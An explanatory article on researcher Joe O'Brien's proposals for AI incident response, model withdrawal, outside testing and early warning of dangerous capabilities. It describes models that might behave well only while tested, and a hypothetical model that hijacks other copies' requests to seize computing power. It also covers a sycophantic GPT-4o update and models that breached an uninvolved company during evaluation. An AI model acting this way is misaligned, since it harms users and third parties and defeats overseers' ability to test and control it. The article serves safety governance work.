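# Joe O'Brien on incident response and early warning for frontier AI

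## O'Brien's career and the problem he took up in 2023

Joe O'Brien is a researcher in AI governance, the study of how companies, governments and other institutions can manage the risks of artificial intelligence. He works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, and most of his writing is about what a company or government should do when a frontier AI model turns out to be dangerous. Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, and they could pose severe risks to public safety. O'Brien has written nearly all of this work with others. The earliest paper on IAPS's list of his publications, from September 2023, sets out a plan for restricting or withdrawing models after release. In 2024 he and his co-authors proposed a way of reporting dangerous capabilities early, and by 2026 he was also writing about the models that companies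 use internally.

O'Brien has a bachelor's degree in environmental studies from the University of Vermont and a master's in technology ethics and policy from Duke University. He held fellowships at Rethink Priorities, a think tank based in California, and at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. He moved from Rethink Priorities to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which Rethink Priorities created. Rethink Priorities announced the institute in *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, and IAPS began publishing in late September 2023. Rethink Priorities still handles the institute's operations under a fiscal sponsorship arrangement, and IAPS answers to the Rethink Priorities board.

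IAPS's funding drew attention early. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, traced it through Rethink Priorities to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. She placed IAPS among groups close to effective altruism, a charity movement that had come to treat an AI catastrophe as a leading concern, and argued that lawmakers also needed to hear from people outside that circle. IAPS takes no money from for-profit organisations. The criticism is relevant to O'Brien's choice of which harms to study. His 2023 paper defines catastrophic risk as harm on the scale of several million deaths or severe disruption of the social and political order, though much of its reasoning about the limits of testing would also apply to smaller harms.

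O'Brien's stated focus has shifted. In January 2024, a note on his summary of *Deployment corrections* (2024) described him as an associate researcher working on corporate governance and accountability. By April 2026, IAPS's page *Joe O'Brien* listed him as a researcher on its Frontier Security team, working mainly on policies to make developers of advanced AI adequately transparent. He has also been a fellow in AI safety entrepreneurship at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). An undated FAS biography places him on a different IAPS team, Policy & Standards, but IAPS's own page is the better guide to its staff.

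### What a developer controls, and how it loses control

A trained language model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs it. Anyone who has the file can run the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on servers they own or rent. They sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send a prompt and get back an answer. Because every exchange passes through servers the developer controls, the developer can log what users ask, refuse a customer, block certain outputs, switch to a different version or shut the model off.

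A developer loses most of this control once it publishes a model's weights. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own hardware, remove its safeguards through further training, and pass it on, and the developer cannot recall the copies. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) therefore left openly published models such as Meta's Llama 2 out of their plan in *Deployment corrections*, because their proposed restrictions would be "largely unenforceable" for such models. They granted that there are good reasons to let outsiders study models in depth, and recommended looking for ways to do so without publishing the weights.

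Theft has the same effect without the developer's consent. An attacker might copy the weights, or collect enough of the model's answers to build an imitation. O'Brien and colleagues also raised the possibility, hypothetical in 2023, that a model might spread copies of itself to other machines as a computer worm does. The testing group ARC Evals had checked GPT-4 and Claude for this ability and found that neither appeared to have it, though both could complete many of the sub-tasks.

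Even a hosted model is rarely under one company's sole control. A business partner may hold a copy of the weights, and other firms build products on the model for customers whom the developer can't identify as easily as its own. O'Brien and colleagues therefore wanted contracts requiring partners to follow the developer's decisions, and saw cloud companies as a second means of control. Most large-scale AI services run on clusters of chips that cloud companies own, so a cloud provider could help to trace who is running a harmful model and cut off the computing power, even where the weights are public. This would help against a large operation but do little about someone running a single copy at home.

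The companies themselves came to treat model weights as something to guard. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR (formerly ARC Evals), lists the security of model weights among the common components of the safety policies that a dozen developers have published. Open models remain the large gap in a plan that depends on hosted access. In July 2026, experts told Axios that open models with easily defeated safeguards were only months from matching a hacking feat that OpenAI's own models had just performed (*OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*). If that forecast is right, such a plan covers only part of the danger.

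### Why tests before release could not suffice

In 2023 most applied work on catastrophic AI risk dealt with the period before a model's release. Developers tested models for dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, hired red teams to attack them and expose their faults, and trained them to refuse harmful requests. GPT-4 went through six months of evaluation before its release. O'Brien and colleagues thought this emphasis was sound, because safety engineers generally prefer removing a hazard from a design to responding to an accident. But they found very little public work on what to do if a model passed its tests and then proved dangerous, which they thought could happen in two ways.

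Tests run before release can miss dangers. The methods were young in 2023, and a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for any team to try them all. Nor was it guaranteed that companies would design the tests well or run them reliably. Better methods could ease these problems in time. A harder limit is that tests take place in a bounded setting, while some dangers arise only after release, when a model interacts with other software and other AI models and is exposed to inventive criminals and attacks on the infrastructure around it.

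O'Brien and colleagues also considered a model that can tell when it is being tested. If such a model had aims its makers did not intend, it might behave well until the test was over, so a good result would be weak evidence that it was safe. In 2023 this was a conjecture about future systems. Their last reason was that some harms build slowly. For example, job losses could leave a critical industry vulnerable, or people could take months to work out a new form of misuse. This fits awkwardly with the rest of the paper, since a harm that accumulates over years may never produce an incident that anyone could respond to. They acknowledged that they did not know whether restricting a model would be effective against slow harms.

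The model can also change after the tests. Its weights may stay the same while people become able to do more with it. Researchers had shown how to connect language models to outside tools, automate the search for effective prompts, and wrap a model in software that lets it plan and act over many steps. Developers also ship frequent updates and may not run the full set of checks on each one. Building a new base model takes months, but any of these improvements can arrive quickly and reach a system that thousands of customers already depend on.

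O'Brien and colleagues illustrated the point with an imaginary company that raises the number of prompts a customer may send per hour. Hobbyists have already built programs that feed a model's output back to it so that it can pursue a goal by itself, but the old limit stalls these programs after a few minutes. Under the new limit they work, start-ups sell them to the public, and someone soon uses them to destabilise a small country's government. No test of the model alone would have found this danger, because it came from a commercial decision to raise the limit combined with other people's software.

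In July 2026, some OpenAI models that were being evaluated for offensive cyber capabilities broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets and had no part in the evaluation. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models autonomously compromising an uninvolved party from end to end. The incident strongly supports the point about immature methods, because the test itself caused the damage. It gives some support to the point about bounded settings, because the harm came through contact with an outside organisation's systems. It is not evidence that models behave better when they detect a test, since these models did harm during one, and Axios reported that researchers had deliberately turned off the safety guardrails. It also does not bear on slow harms or on improvements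 made after release.

There is also evidence that checks before release can catch serious dangers. By May 2026 Anthropic had disclosed that its Mythos Preview model showed cyber capabilities that the company judged too dangerous for public release. Rosen and Covino, in *After Mythos*, took this disclosure as a reason for government action. O'Brien and colleagues had claimed only that such checks were unlikely to find every catastrophic risk, a modest claim that is hard to refute. It would be more useful to know how often the checks miss something grave, but the 2023 paper gives examples of models misbehaving after release and no estimate.

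### Outside scrutiny and the ASPIRE framework

One remedy for gaps in a developer's own tests is to have other people test as well. O'Brien was the third of ten authors on a paper about how to do this, *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023), and listed both the Centre for the Governance of AI and IAPS as his affiliations. The paper treats AI governance as partly a problem of information. Users, civil society and policymakers need to know what a model can do, whether it reliably acts as its developer and users intend, and how it affects the world, but the company that built it holds most of that knowledge.

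The authors hold developers primarily responsible for safety and value their risk assessments, but give two reasons for not relying on those assessments alone. First, a company may misrepresent what it knows. Tobacco firms hid evidence of harm for about fifty years, and AI developers will face similar incentives when they describe the risks of their own products. Second, a company may miss risks, because it has reason to avoid looking too hard and because even an earnest developer is unlikely to find every important flaw in a system whose inner workings are so poorly understood. Outsiders bring different skills and motives, but they can also fail, as Enron's auditors did, and a failed audit can create a false sense of security. The six requirements whose initials spell ASPIRE are meant to prevent that.

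First, outside testers need enough access to query a model automatically and in bulk, train it further, and study older versions and closely related models. They also need the base model, which lacks the added safety training and so shows what a user might obtain by defeating the safeguards. This access raises the risk of a leak, the loss of control described above. The authors propose giving testers a controlled interface, so they can study even the base model while the weights stay with the developer.

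The S stands for a searching attitude, which means looking for unknown dangers as well as running standard tests. Volkswagen designed cars that met emissions limits only when regulators were testing them, and an AI developer could similarly tune a model to a fixed benchmark. Anderljung and colleagues propose having several teams compete to break the same model, paying more to those that succeed, and legally protecting testers who act in good faith.

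Proportionality means more scrutiny for models that are more capable, more novel in design, intended for sensitive uses or likely to affect many people. But nobody knows how capable a model is before testing it, so the authors would have regulators start from a prediction based on earlier models and adjust the scrutiny as results come in.

For testing to be independent, a developer has to give up some control over who the testers are, how much they earn, what they may examine and by what methods, how much access they get, and what happens to their findings. A company could use its control over any of these to avoid embarrassment, and control over access alone would let it block the testing. This requirement is in tension with the next one, resources, because the paper also calls for developers to supply enough money and computing power for the work. Developers must therefore pay the testers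 but not choose them, and the paper leaves the mechanism for later.

Safety testing also takes time. Anderljung and colleagues blame the Boeing 737 MAX crashes in part on a rushed certification, and recommend at least six months of outside scrutiny or red-teaming for the frontier models of 2023, with more as risks grow. But IAPS's summary of a later report describes companies running their most capable models internally for weeks before public release, which leaves no time for six months of outside testing of the finished model.

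Expertise, the final E, has to come from many people because no single team understands everything a general-purpose model might affect. In some subjects, experts are very scarce. For example, few people outside government know enough about biological weapons to judge whether a model would help someone make one.

Anderljung and colleagues wanted scrutiny to begin during development and continue after release, when it could inform decisions about whether to restrict or recall a model offered through an API. They acknowledged that outside testers would still miss some important risks, and that the testers' findings matter only if someone acts on them. Regulators and the public may need more power over developers than they had in 2023. A developer that accepts the findings also needs a working way to withdraw a model from customers who depend on it.

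## A 2023 plan for restricting or withdrawing released models

The 2023 paper takes its title from deployment corrections, which are restrictions that a developer places on a released model in response to danger, from blocking one user to destroying the model. O'Brien and colleagues wanted developers to have many options between those extremes, so they could act early and harm their customers less. They list 20 tools in five classes, drawing heavily on a 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues about testing models for extreme risks.

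### Five kinds of restriction

Restricting users works best when the danger comes from particular people. If the developer knows who they are, it can put them on a blocklist. If it doesn't, or if there are too many of them, it can cut off everyone except users on an allowlist. Both tools work best on direct customers. People who use the model through another company's app are harder to identify, so the developer needs that company to identify its users and share that information.

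Limiting how often people can use a model, for example by capping prompts per hour, reduces the scale of a harm but does not remove its source. Such limits suit misinformation, where much of the harm comes from volume. In the hypothetical case described earlier, people use a higher hourly limit to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for several months while it identifies those responsible, but exempts critical customers on an allowlist, such as emergency services.

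A cap is little help when one answer could cause a disaster. For dangerous biological or chemical designs, the authors recommend restricting capabilities with a filter that automatically blocks outputs such as viral genome sequences. A developer can also stop customers from training the model further, or limit its ability to set itself new tasks. Developers can also retrain the model to remove a dangerous capability, but the authors warn that one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, only steers a model away from certain answers and leaves the underlying ability in place.

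Restrictions on use apply to settings where a failure would be especially harmful. A developer can prohibit high-stakes applications such as self-driving cars, or block the model's access to web browsers and other software it could use to act.

The last class is shutdown. The developer can take the model off the market, bar its return until an independent review approves, cut power to the machines that run it, or destroy the model. In one of the paper's scenarios, attackers use a leaked rival model to defeat a company's filters faster than its staff can repair them, and the company's model starts giving out a process for making airborne rabies. The company considers keeping its allowlisted customers connected but decides against it because the leaked model could help attackers hijack their accounts.

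Companies had withdrawn models before. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours for toxic output, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model that invented facts, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that these were easy cases, because few customers had built anything on either model.

### Who acts, and when

The plan has four stages, which the authors adapted from a guide to computer security incidents by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Incident response is the organised work that runs from preparing for a harmful event to learning from it. The authors want it to have one clear owner inside the company, and suggest a security operations center, a team on duty around the clock that monitors an organisation's systems and responds to threats.

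In the preparation stage, the developer works out what could go wrong, chooses the triggers for action, and writes a response plan that gives each person a role. It also agrees with its customers on fallbacks, which can be an older model, other software or a human operator. In the paper's example, the threat is that a model might let more people design biological weapons. The trigger is evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or a harmless agent that takes similar abilities to design. The developer then holds an emergency meeting and decides to let only safety-critical users keep the model, while everyone else goes back to the previous generation until engineers have fixed the problem.

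The authors would automate a response where a human would be too slow and the damage irreversible, as when a model is about to output a pathogen design or an attacker is copying the model's weights. They would also let people act when no preset trigger has fired, because no company will foresee every danger. People may also decide to hold back, since security teams sometimes leave an intruder alone for a while to learn who they are and what they want.

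A company must also decide how many people can order a restriction. The authors describe Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on a production line stop it, and a similar system at Amazon that lets customer service staff pull a defective product from sale. They don't recommend a particular way for AI companies to divide this authority.

Monitoring uses repeated tests of the released model, automated scanning of prompts and answers, reports from users and outside researchers, and the news. Staff classify each alert as a real incident, an approved activity such as a security exercise, or a false alarm. An analyst passes serious cases to the center's director, who can take them to the chief information security officer.

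During execution, the company alerts the government and any developers whose models may share the flaw, judges how severe the incident is, and moves critical customers to their fallbacks. It then has to contain the harm and remedy the cause. If a user is designing a pathogen, the company can contain the harm by disabling the account. If the user has already circulated the design, containment of that incident has failed, though restricting access may still stop others from doing the same. To remedy the cause, the company has to change the model so that it no longer gives such help. That can take a long time, and engineers must check that the repair hasn't caused new faults.

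O'Brien and colleagues set an "extremely high bar" for returning a model to the market after it has proved capable of catastrophic failure. The company must show through extensive testing, ideally with outside auditors and red teams, that it has resolved the problem. Without a robust fix, the model stays off the market. They also recommend exceptions to the uptime guarantees in service contracts, so that a company isn't under pressure to restore a dangerous model. Recovery ends with a review of the root cause and why the company's earlier checks missed it.

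### A night shutdown, worked through

The paper's third scenario puts these stages together. Model D has internet access and has been on sale for a week. Between 1 and 2 a.m., about 15% of requests get irrelevant answers, and over the next hour the share rises to about 30%. Only a tenth of these answers go directly to a person, who can mark them as unsatisfactory. The rest go to automated software. The company has set access to close automatically for all but a few essential users if 3% of answers are marked unsatisfactory.

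The authors don't say what the 3% is a percentage of, and the answer determines when the limit trips. Suppose that people and software receive wrong answers equally often, and that users flag every wrong answer they see. If the 3% is a share of all requests, flags in the first hour come to a tenth of 15%, or 1.5%, which is under the limit. They reach 3% only when the rate of wrong answers has doubled to 30%. If users flagged only half of the wrong answers they saw, flags would still be at 1.5% at that point and the limit wouldn't trip. But if the 3% is a share of the answers that people see, flags would be at about 15% from the start and the limit would trip almost at once.

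In the scenario, the limit takes effect, but the essential users who keep access still get unrelated answers to about 15% of their requests. The night team finds that these answers all involve biological data. It confirms with a few customers that they sent no such requests, and by 5 a.m. it concludes there has been a hack.

The chief executive and the chief information security officer are asleep. The team's lead consults the playbook and decides that the level of risk, the scale of the problem and the unknown cause justify an emergency shutdown without further authorisation. The team alerts its contacts in government and at the companies that supply its computing power, then shuts the model down.

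Later tests show that Model D did the hacking. A user had asked one copy of the model to develop a universal antiviral. To get more computing power, that copy intercepted requests to other copies and replaced them with pieces of its own task. The company keeps the model off and cancels plans to train it further. It won't fall back on an earlier model, as it usually would, until it knows whether that model could do the same. It also presses other developers to agree that, until someone has designed a test for this behaviour, no existing model trained with more than 70% of Model D's computing power should have internet access and no new one should be released.

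The scenario is a good argument for settling authority in advance, because the lead could act before anyone knew the cause. It is less reassuring about speed, since about four hours pass between the first wrong answers and the full shutdown, and the essential users are exposed throughout. O'Brien and his co-authors cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault.

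### Objections and replies

The plan cannot restrict or withdraw models with public weights, except where a cloud company can shut down a large operation running one. O'Brien and colleagues also worried that open models would soon match whatever ability had led a company to withdraw a closed one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors, puts open models 3 to 12 months behind the leading ones. On that estimate, withdrawing a leading closed model would keep its abilities out of public hands for a year at most.

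Staff who see too many false alarms stop treating alerts as emergencies, and an automatic system may respond to a false alarm by withdrawing a model that customers need. O'Brien and colleagues propose a scale of responses, with a low threshold for mild steps such as filtering and a high one for shutdown. The scale is sensible, but their own scenario doesn't follow it. In it, a rise in user complaints, which an ordinary software bug could also cause, leads straight to a near-total shutdown.

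Customers also come to depend on a model, and a sudden withdrawal could break their products or, in some industries, cause deaths. O'Brien and his coauthors expected this problem to grow as more people adopted AI for more sensitive work. They propose requiring fallbacks in contracts, warning critical customers first and compensating people for lost service. They acknowledge that some customers will neglect their backups and that some substitutes won't work, such as a model that fails on long prompts because it can process less text at once. For a few uses, such as the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, they suggest that limiting AI's role may be safer than relying on a fallback.

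Their reply is weakest on competition. A cautious firm that withdraws its model may lose customers to a rival that keeps a similar one on sale. The authors point to the voluntary commitments that leading companies had made to the White House, and to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had just formed, but neither obliged a rival to withdraw anything. The paper only briefly mentions two ideas that would change the incentives more directly. One is penalties for companies that fail to withdraw a dangerous model. The other is a shared fund, like those shipowners use to pool large losses, that would cover part of the cost of withdrawing one. The authors also concede that competition could lead companies to play down risks before release and rely too heavily on corrections afterwards.

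The paper gives examples of thresholds but sets none. It also leaves open who should share the power to order a restriction, what tests a repaired model must pass, and what to do about a fault that a company can't fix. In a 2025 report for the research organisation RAND, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found that there were still no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over an AI system should trigger an emergency response. They also warned that containment may fail if the system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the problem.

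### Two withdrawals of GPT-4o

OpenAI has since publicly withdrawn models, though never in response to a catastrophe of the kind the plan was written for. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released the update anyway because it had no specific test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and a small group of trial users liked the new version.

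The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday, OpenAI reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In the plan's terms, the new prompt was containment and the old version was the fallback. The company then published a review and committed to blocking future launches over bad behaviour even when the measurements look good.

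This shows that a developer can reverse an update to a very widely used product within days. It was an easy case, because OpenAI had been running the previous version only the week before and users lost little by returning to it. Even so, the bad version was available for several days, and restoring the old one took a full day, partly to keep the service stable. A developer might have less time to respond to a dangerous capability.

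A smaller reversal in June 2025 came closer to the monitoring the authors had in mind. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company rolled back a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it because automated tools had detected an increase in flagged content. The notes don't specify what threshold applied or whether a person made the decision.

In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, and many users protested. One user, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, wrote that the model had helped them through anxiety and depression. Within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring it back, and by 12 August all paying users had it again. Willison (2025) noted that the removal affected only ChatGPT, and that businesses could still use the older models through the API. OpenAI (2026) later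 said that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their work to a new model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

OpenAI's reversal on GPT-4o shows that O'Brien and colleagues looked for dependence mainly in the wrong place. They were most concerned about critical infrastructure and business software, and thought a public announcement and an email might be enough for individual subscribers. In August the pressure came from individual subscribers, some of them emotionally attached to the model, and no backup system would have satisfied them. OpenAI had not removed GPT-4o for being dangerous, however, so the reversal doesn't show that a company would restore a dangerous model under pressure.

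OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Altman had promised plenty of notice, but subscribers got about two weeks. OpenAI's *Deprecations* guarantees API customers at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require faster action. That exception gives the company the kind of contractual freedom the 2023 plan called for.

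### Reception

The clearest citations of the paper come from its authors and their colleagues. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), which Ee co-wrote, reproduces its four-stage diagram and repeats its argument for restricting models after release. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), O'Brien's next major proposal, recommends the same five kinds of restriction for models that may present a risk.

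The best candidate for independent use of the 2023 paper is an article in Tech Policy Press (2024), which mentions no tie between its author and IAPS. It uses the paper's four stages and toolkit to judge the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. None had a detailed plan for incidents after release. Anthropic, for example, had committed to developing procedures but gave no further details. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) also repeats, word for word, the paper's line about a documented response plan with clear roles. This shows that the paper had reached people compiling safety measures, but not that any developer had adopted it.

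In 2026, Casper and Mindermann made societal resilience, which includes incident response, a fourth main area of their agenda because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks incident response playbooks third for cost-effectiveness among the measures it considers, and its examples include revoking API access and returning to an earlier version known to be safe. These overlap with the 2023 toolkit, but O'Brien and his co-authors had borrowed from cybersecurity, so the overlap is weak evidence that their work influenced the later paper.

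Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026) similarly complains that companies' policies concentrate on prevention and neglect what happens when prevention fails. It cites the RAND report but not *Deployment corrections*. It proposes a way to get rival companies to act together, the problem that O'Brien and his co-authors handled least well. A public authority would publish a set of scenarios, and AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and with what resources. Companies might post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act when their own triggers were met. Mengesha acknowledges that some might still file detailed plans that they had neither the capacity nor the intention to carry out.

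## A 2024 plan for reporting dangerous capabilities early

When a developer restricts its own model, that does not restrict a rival's model with the same ability, or protect the hospital or power grid that either model could help someone attack. Other people have to do that, and they need to hear of the danger in time. In June 2024 O'Brien, Ee, Jam Kraprayoon, Bill Anderson-Samways, Oscar Delaney and Williams proposed a way to warn them in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (CDDC). A dual-use capability is an ability of an AI model that could seriously threaten security or public safety and may also be useful for defence. CDDC takes its working definition from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order's examples are helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through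 deception.

### The practice behind the plan

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the cybersecurity practice of telling those who can fix a software flaw before telling the public. A researcher reports the flaw privately to the software's maker, sometimes through a go-between such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, and the maker writes a patch. Under the convention Anthropic describes, the details become public 90 days after the discovery or, if a patch is ready sooner, about 45 days after the patch is released, so that users have time to update.

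CDDC borrows this order of telling people, though the authors call the borrowing loose. The two processes differ in how the problem is fixed. A software flaw belongs to a particular program, and the danger largely passes once the maker has patched it and users have updated. A dangerous capability comes from general progress in AI. Its developer can filter it or withdraw the model, but another company may train a model with the same ability a few months later, and falling costs will eventually let many more people obtain it. Defenders therefore have to fix whatever the capability threatens, such as vulnerable software or weak checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Because no single patch removes the danger, there is no obvious date for publication, and the authors set no equivalent of the 90-day limit.

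The plan gives defenders time to prepare before an attack only if hostile actors do not know that the capability exists or cannot get a model that has it. A leak, a spy or a post on social media can end the secrecy. Hostile actors can gain access if the weights are stolen or published too early, if permissions inside the company are careless, or if a rival trains a model with the same capability. For models that might escape human control, the plan also requires the developer's security to be good enough to contain the model, because keeping the capability secret from outsiders does not protect against the model itself.

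Open models fit this scheme badly, because control of access is gone on the day of release and secrecy probably won't last long.

### The route of a report

A report starts with a finder, who may work on a developer's testing team, at a contractor such as METR, in a government laboratory or independently. The finder sends evidence to a coordinator, a clearinghouse whose staff decide what kind of danger the report describes and how urgent it is. They then pass the report to defenders, the organizations that can do something about the danger, including government agencies, AI companies, cloud providers and firms that make DNA to order.

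Defending agencies would belong to standing working groups, one for each kind of risk, so the coordinator could alert a whole group at once. The plan tentatively puts the Department of Health and Human Services in charge of biological weapons risks and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge of cyberattack risks. Threats of hundreds of deaths or more would go to the President and the National Security Council. After a warning, an agency could order tests of similar models to see how widely the capability had spread, a developer could pause its work or apply deployment corrections, and a cloud provider could refuse to host the model.

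### Four gaps and 66 interviews

CDDC identifies four gaps in the American system of 2024. One, the evaluation gap, was a lack of reliable tests and of agreement on which capabilities were dangerous. Some interviewees added that a test written for one company's model could be hard to run on another's. CDDC does little to address this gap because it assumes that tests exist and will improve. The plan depends heavily on that assumption, since a warning system can pass on only what finders detect.

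The reporting gap existed because people had good reasons to keep quiet. Companies feared leaks and bad publicity. Their employees had no whistleblower protection, and many had signed non-disclosure agreements. Someone who found a dangerous capability could even break the law by checking it, for example by making a controlled substance to see whether a model's design for it worked. There was also a coordination gap, because no federal office had both the task and the staff to sort reports and send them on. The defence gap was in acting on those reports. Some agencies already handled biological or cyber threats, but none was clearly responsible for models that deceive people or act on their own. The plan tentatively assigned deception to CISA and left models that act on their own with the coordinator until someone better suited could take over.

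These findings rest on desk research and interviews with 66 experts from government, industry, civil society and academia, seven of whom attended a pilot workshop. Interviews can reveal things that documents seldom record, such as why a company would hesitate to report. They also led the authors to change their recommendations substantially. But interviews can't show that the system would prevent harm. The authors chose whom to interview, and taking part did not imply endorsement of the result. They describe broad agreement that existing definitions were too vague, but don't say how many experts supported each recommendation.

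### Who would have to act

The seven recommendations give the most work to Congress, which would create the coordinator, strengthen the duty to report, and fund the US AI Safety Institute so that officials could test models or audit companies' own tests. Congress or the President would choose the agencies to lead the working groups. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), or a private body instead, would work with the industry to develop a common language for reports. The authors wanted this language to indicate a decision, as in a cybersecurity scheme that sorts flaws under headings such as "track", "attend" and "act". Developers would set up a channel for reports from independent researchers, write response plans for particular capabilities, and help the working groups look for abilities that could strengthen defences.

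The authors saw no obvious home for the coordinator. Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024) considered the same four candidates in a shorter memo for the Federation of American Scientists, *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*. They picked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls.

| Candidate | In its favour | Against it |
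|---|---|---|
| BIS | Already received reports under Executive Order 14110; knew AI hardware and its suppliers | Poorly placed to share reports widely with other agencies |
| US AI Safety Institute | Expertise in AI safety; part of NIST, which is not a regulator, so companies might report more freely | Public concern that NIST had too little money |
| CISA | Long experience of exchanging threat information with agencies and companies | Its incident hotline had no AI experts by default |
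| Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, Energy Department | Links to national laboratories, classified test facilities and nuclear specialists | Much smaller than the others |

Both documents estimate the cost at about $8 million a year, including $6 million for 15 staff. The office would handle between 100 and 1,000 reports a year, or roughly 7 to 67 per staff member. Kraprayoon and colleagues would require reports only on models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They wanted officials to be able to change that threshold, for example by lowering it to 10²⁵ if better methods made smaller models dangerous.

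### How the existing duty ended

The memo's choice of BIS relied on a reporting duty that did not last. Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report the results of their red-team tests. BIS then proposed a rule that would require companies to report every quarter and answer follow-up questions, as Pistillo and Stix (2024) explain in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*. The legal basis was a section of the Defense Production Act that the government had previously used only for limited surveys of the defence industry. The CDDC paper expressed doubt that this section could support a complex and permanent system, and Kraprayoon and colleagues warned that the next administration might overturn the duty.

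President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, removing the instruction behind both the duty and the proposed rule, and much of the case for BIS. The authors had described a fallback in which companies report voluntarily under agreements that limit how agencies may use the information. The US AI Safety Institute's existing testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI provided some groundwork for this. But under a voluntary system, the companies with the most to hide report the least. The European Union's AI Act still requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the test for high-impact capabilities, which Pistillo and Stix consider too late.

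### The cyber scenario and Claude Mythos Preview

In one of the paper's two scenarios, a leading company is partway through training a model when tests show a leap in the model's ability to find and exploit flaws in the software of critical infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator, who passes the report to CISA. CISA verifies the result, finds it alarming and alerts the National Security Council, while the company tightens its security. Federal agencies and the company then use the model to find software flaws in several industries so that operators can patch them. A year later a hostile country builds a similar model and attacks, with minimal effect.

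Something close to this happened in early 2026. Anthropic let its staff begin using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February, after a 24-hour review to check that it would not damage the company's own systems. Testing then showed that the model was far better than earlier models at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. Anthropic gave it to outside testers, including government organisations, and some corporate partners used it for several weeks before the public heard of it. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the model on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began. It named 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. This was a case of differential access, giving defenders earlier or fuller access than others.

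Anthropic made the decision itself. Its scaling policy, a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, did not require it to hold the model back, and it chose which organisations would get the model. In its announcement, Anthropic mentioned "ongoing discussions" with US officials about the model's cyber capabilities but gave no agencies or dates, so it is unclear whether officials or corporate partners learned of those capabilities first. Under CDDC, the coordinator would have been among the first to know and would have decided which agencies to tell.

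CDDC would also have kept the capability secret while defenders worked. After 7 April hostile actors knew that such a model existed, so protection depended on preventing them from getting it. Anthropic had little choice about going public, since a secret shared with more than 50 organisations would probably not have lasted, and the announcement warned defenders who had no access. The individual flaws stayed secret under ordinary vulnerability disclosure, and over 99% of those found had no patch when Anthropic published its technical account.

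That figure makes the scenario's happy ending look optimistic. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) described checking, disclosing and patching them as the bottleneck. Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so, and expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Operators in the scenario have a similar head start, and they manage to patch the major flaws before it runs out.

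The case supports the authors' claim that a dangerous ability can be used for defence, and it shows that a company can organise an early warning by itself. It is weaker evidence that other companies would do so. A developer with less interest in safety, or a greater need for revenue, could have put the model on sale and told nobody.

Two months later, according to Hersman's *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026), the government acted on its own initiative. On 12 June it forced Anthropic to take down two newer models, Mythos 5 and a version with more safeguards called Fable 5. It did so because of a way around the safeguards, which Anthropic considered too narrow to justify the order. The two sides reached an agreement, and access returned on 30 June. Hersman calls the episode a "pickup game" because both sides made up the rules as they went, with no standard process and no shared facts. A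 coordinator might have supplied the facts, but it would not have settled who had the authority to order a withdrawal, or on what evidence.

### Objections and replies

An office that collects reports of the most dangerous AI capabilities is an obvious target for spies. The CDDC paper proposes very strong security and recommends that the coordinator collect only the information it needs to sort a report. This limits what a thief could learn, but the plan tries to keep even the existence of a capability secret.

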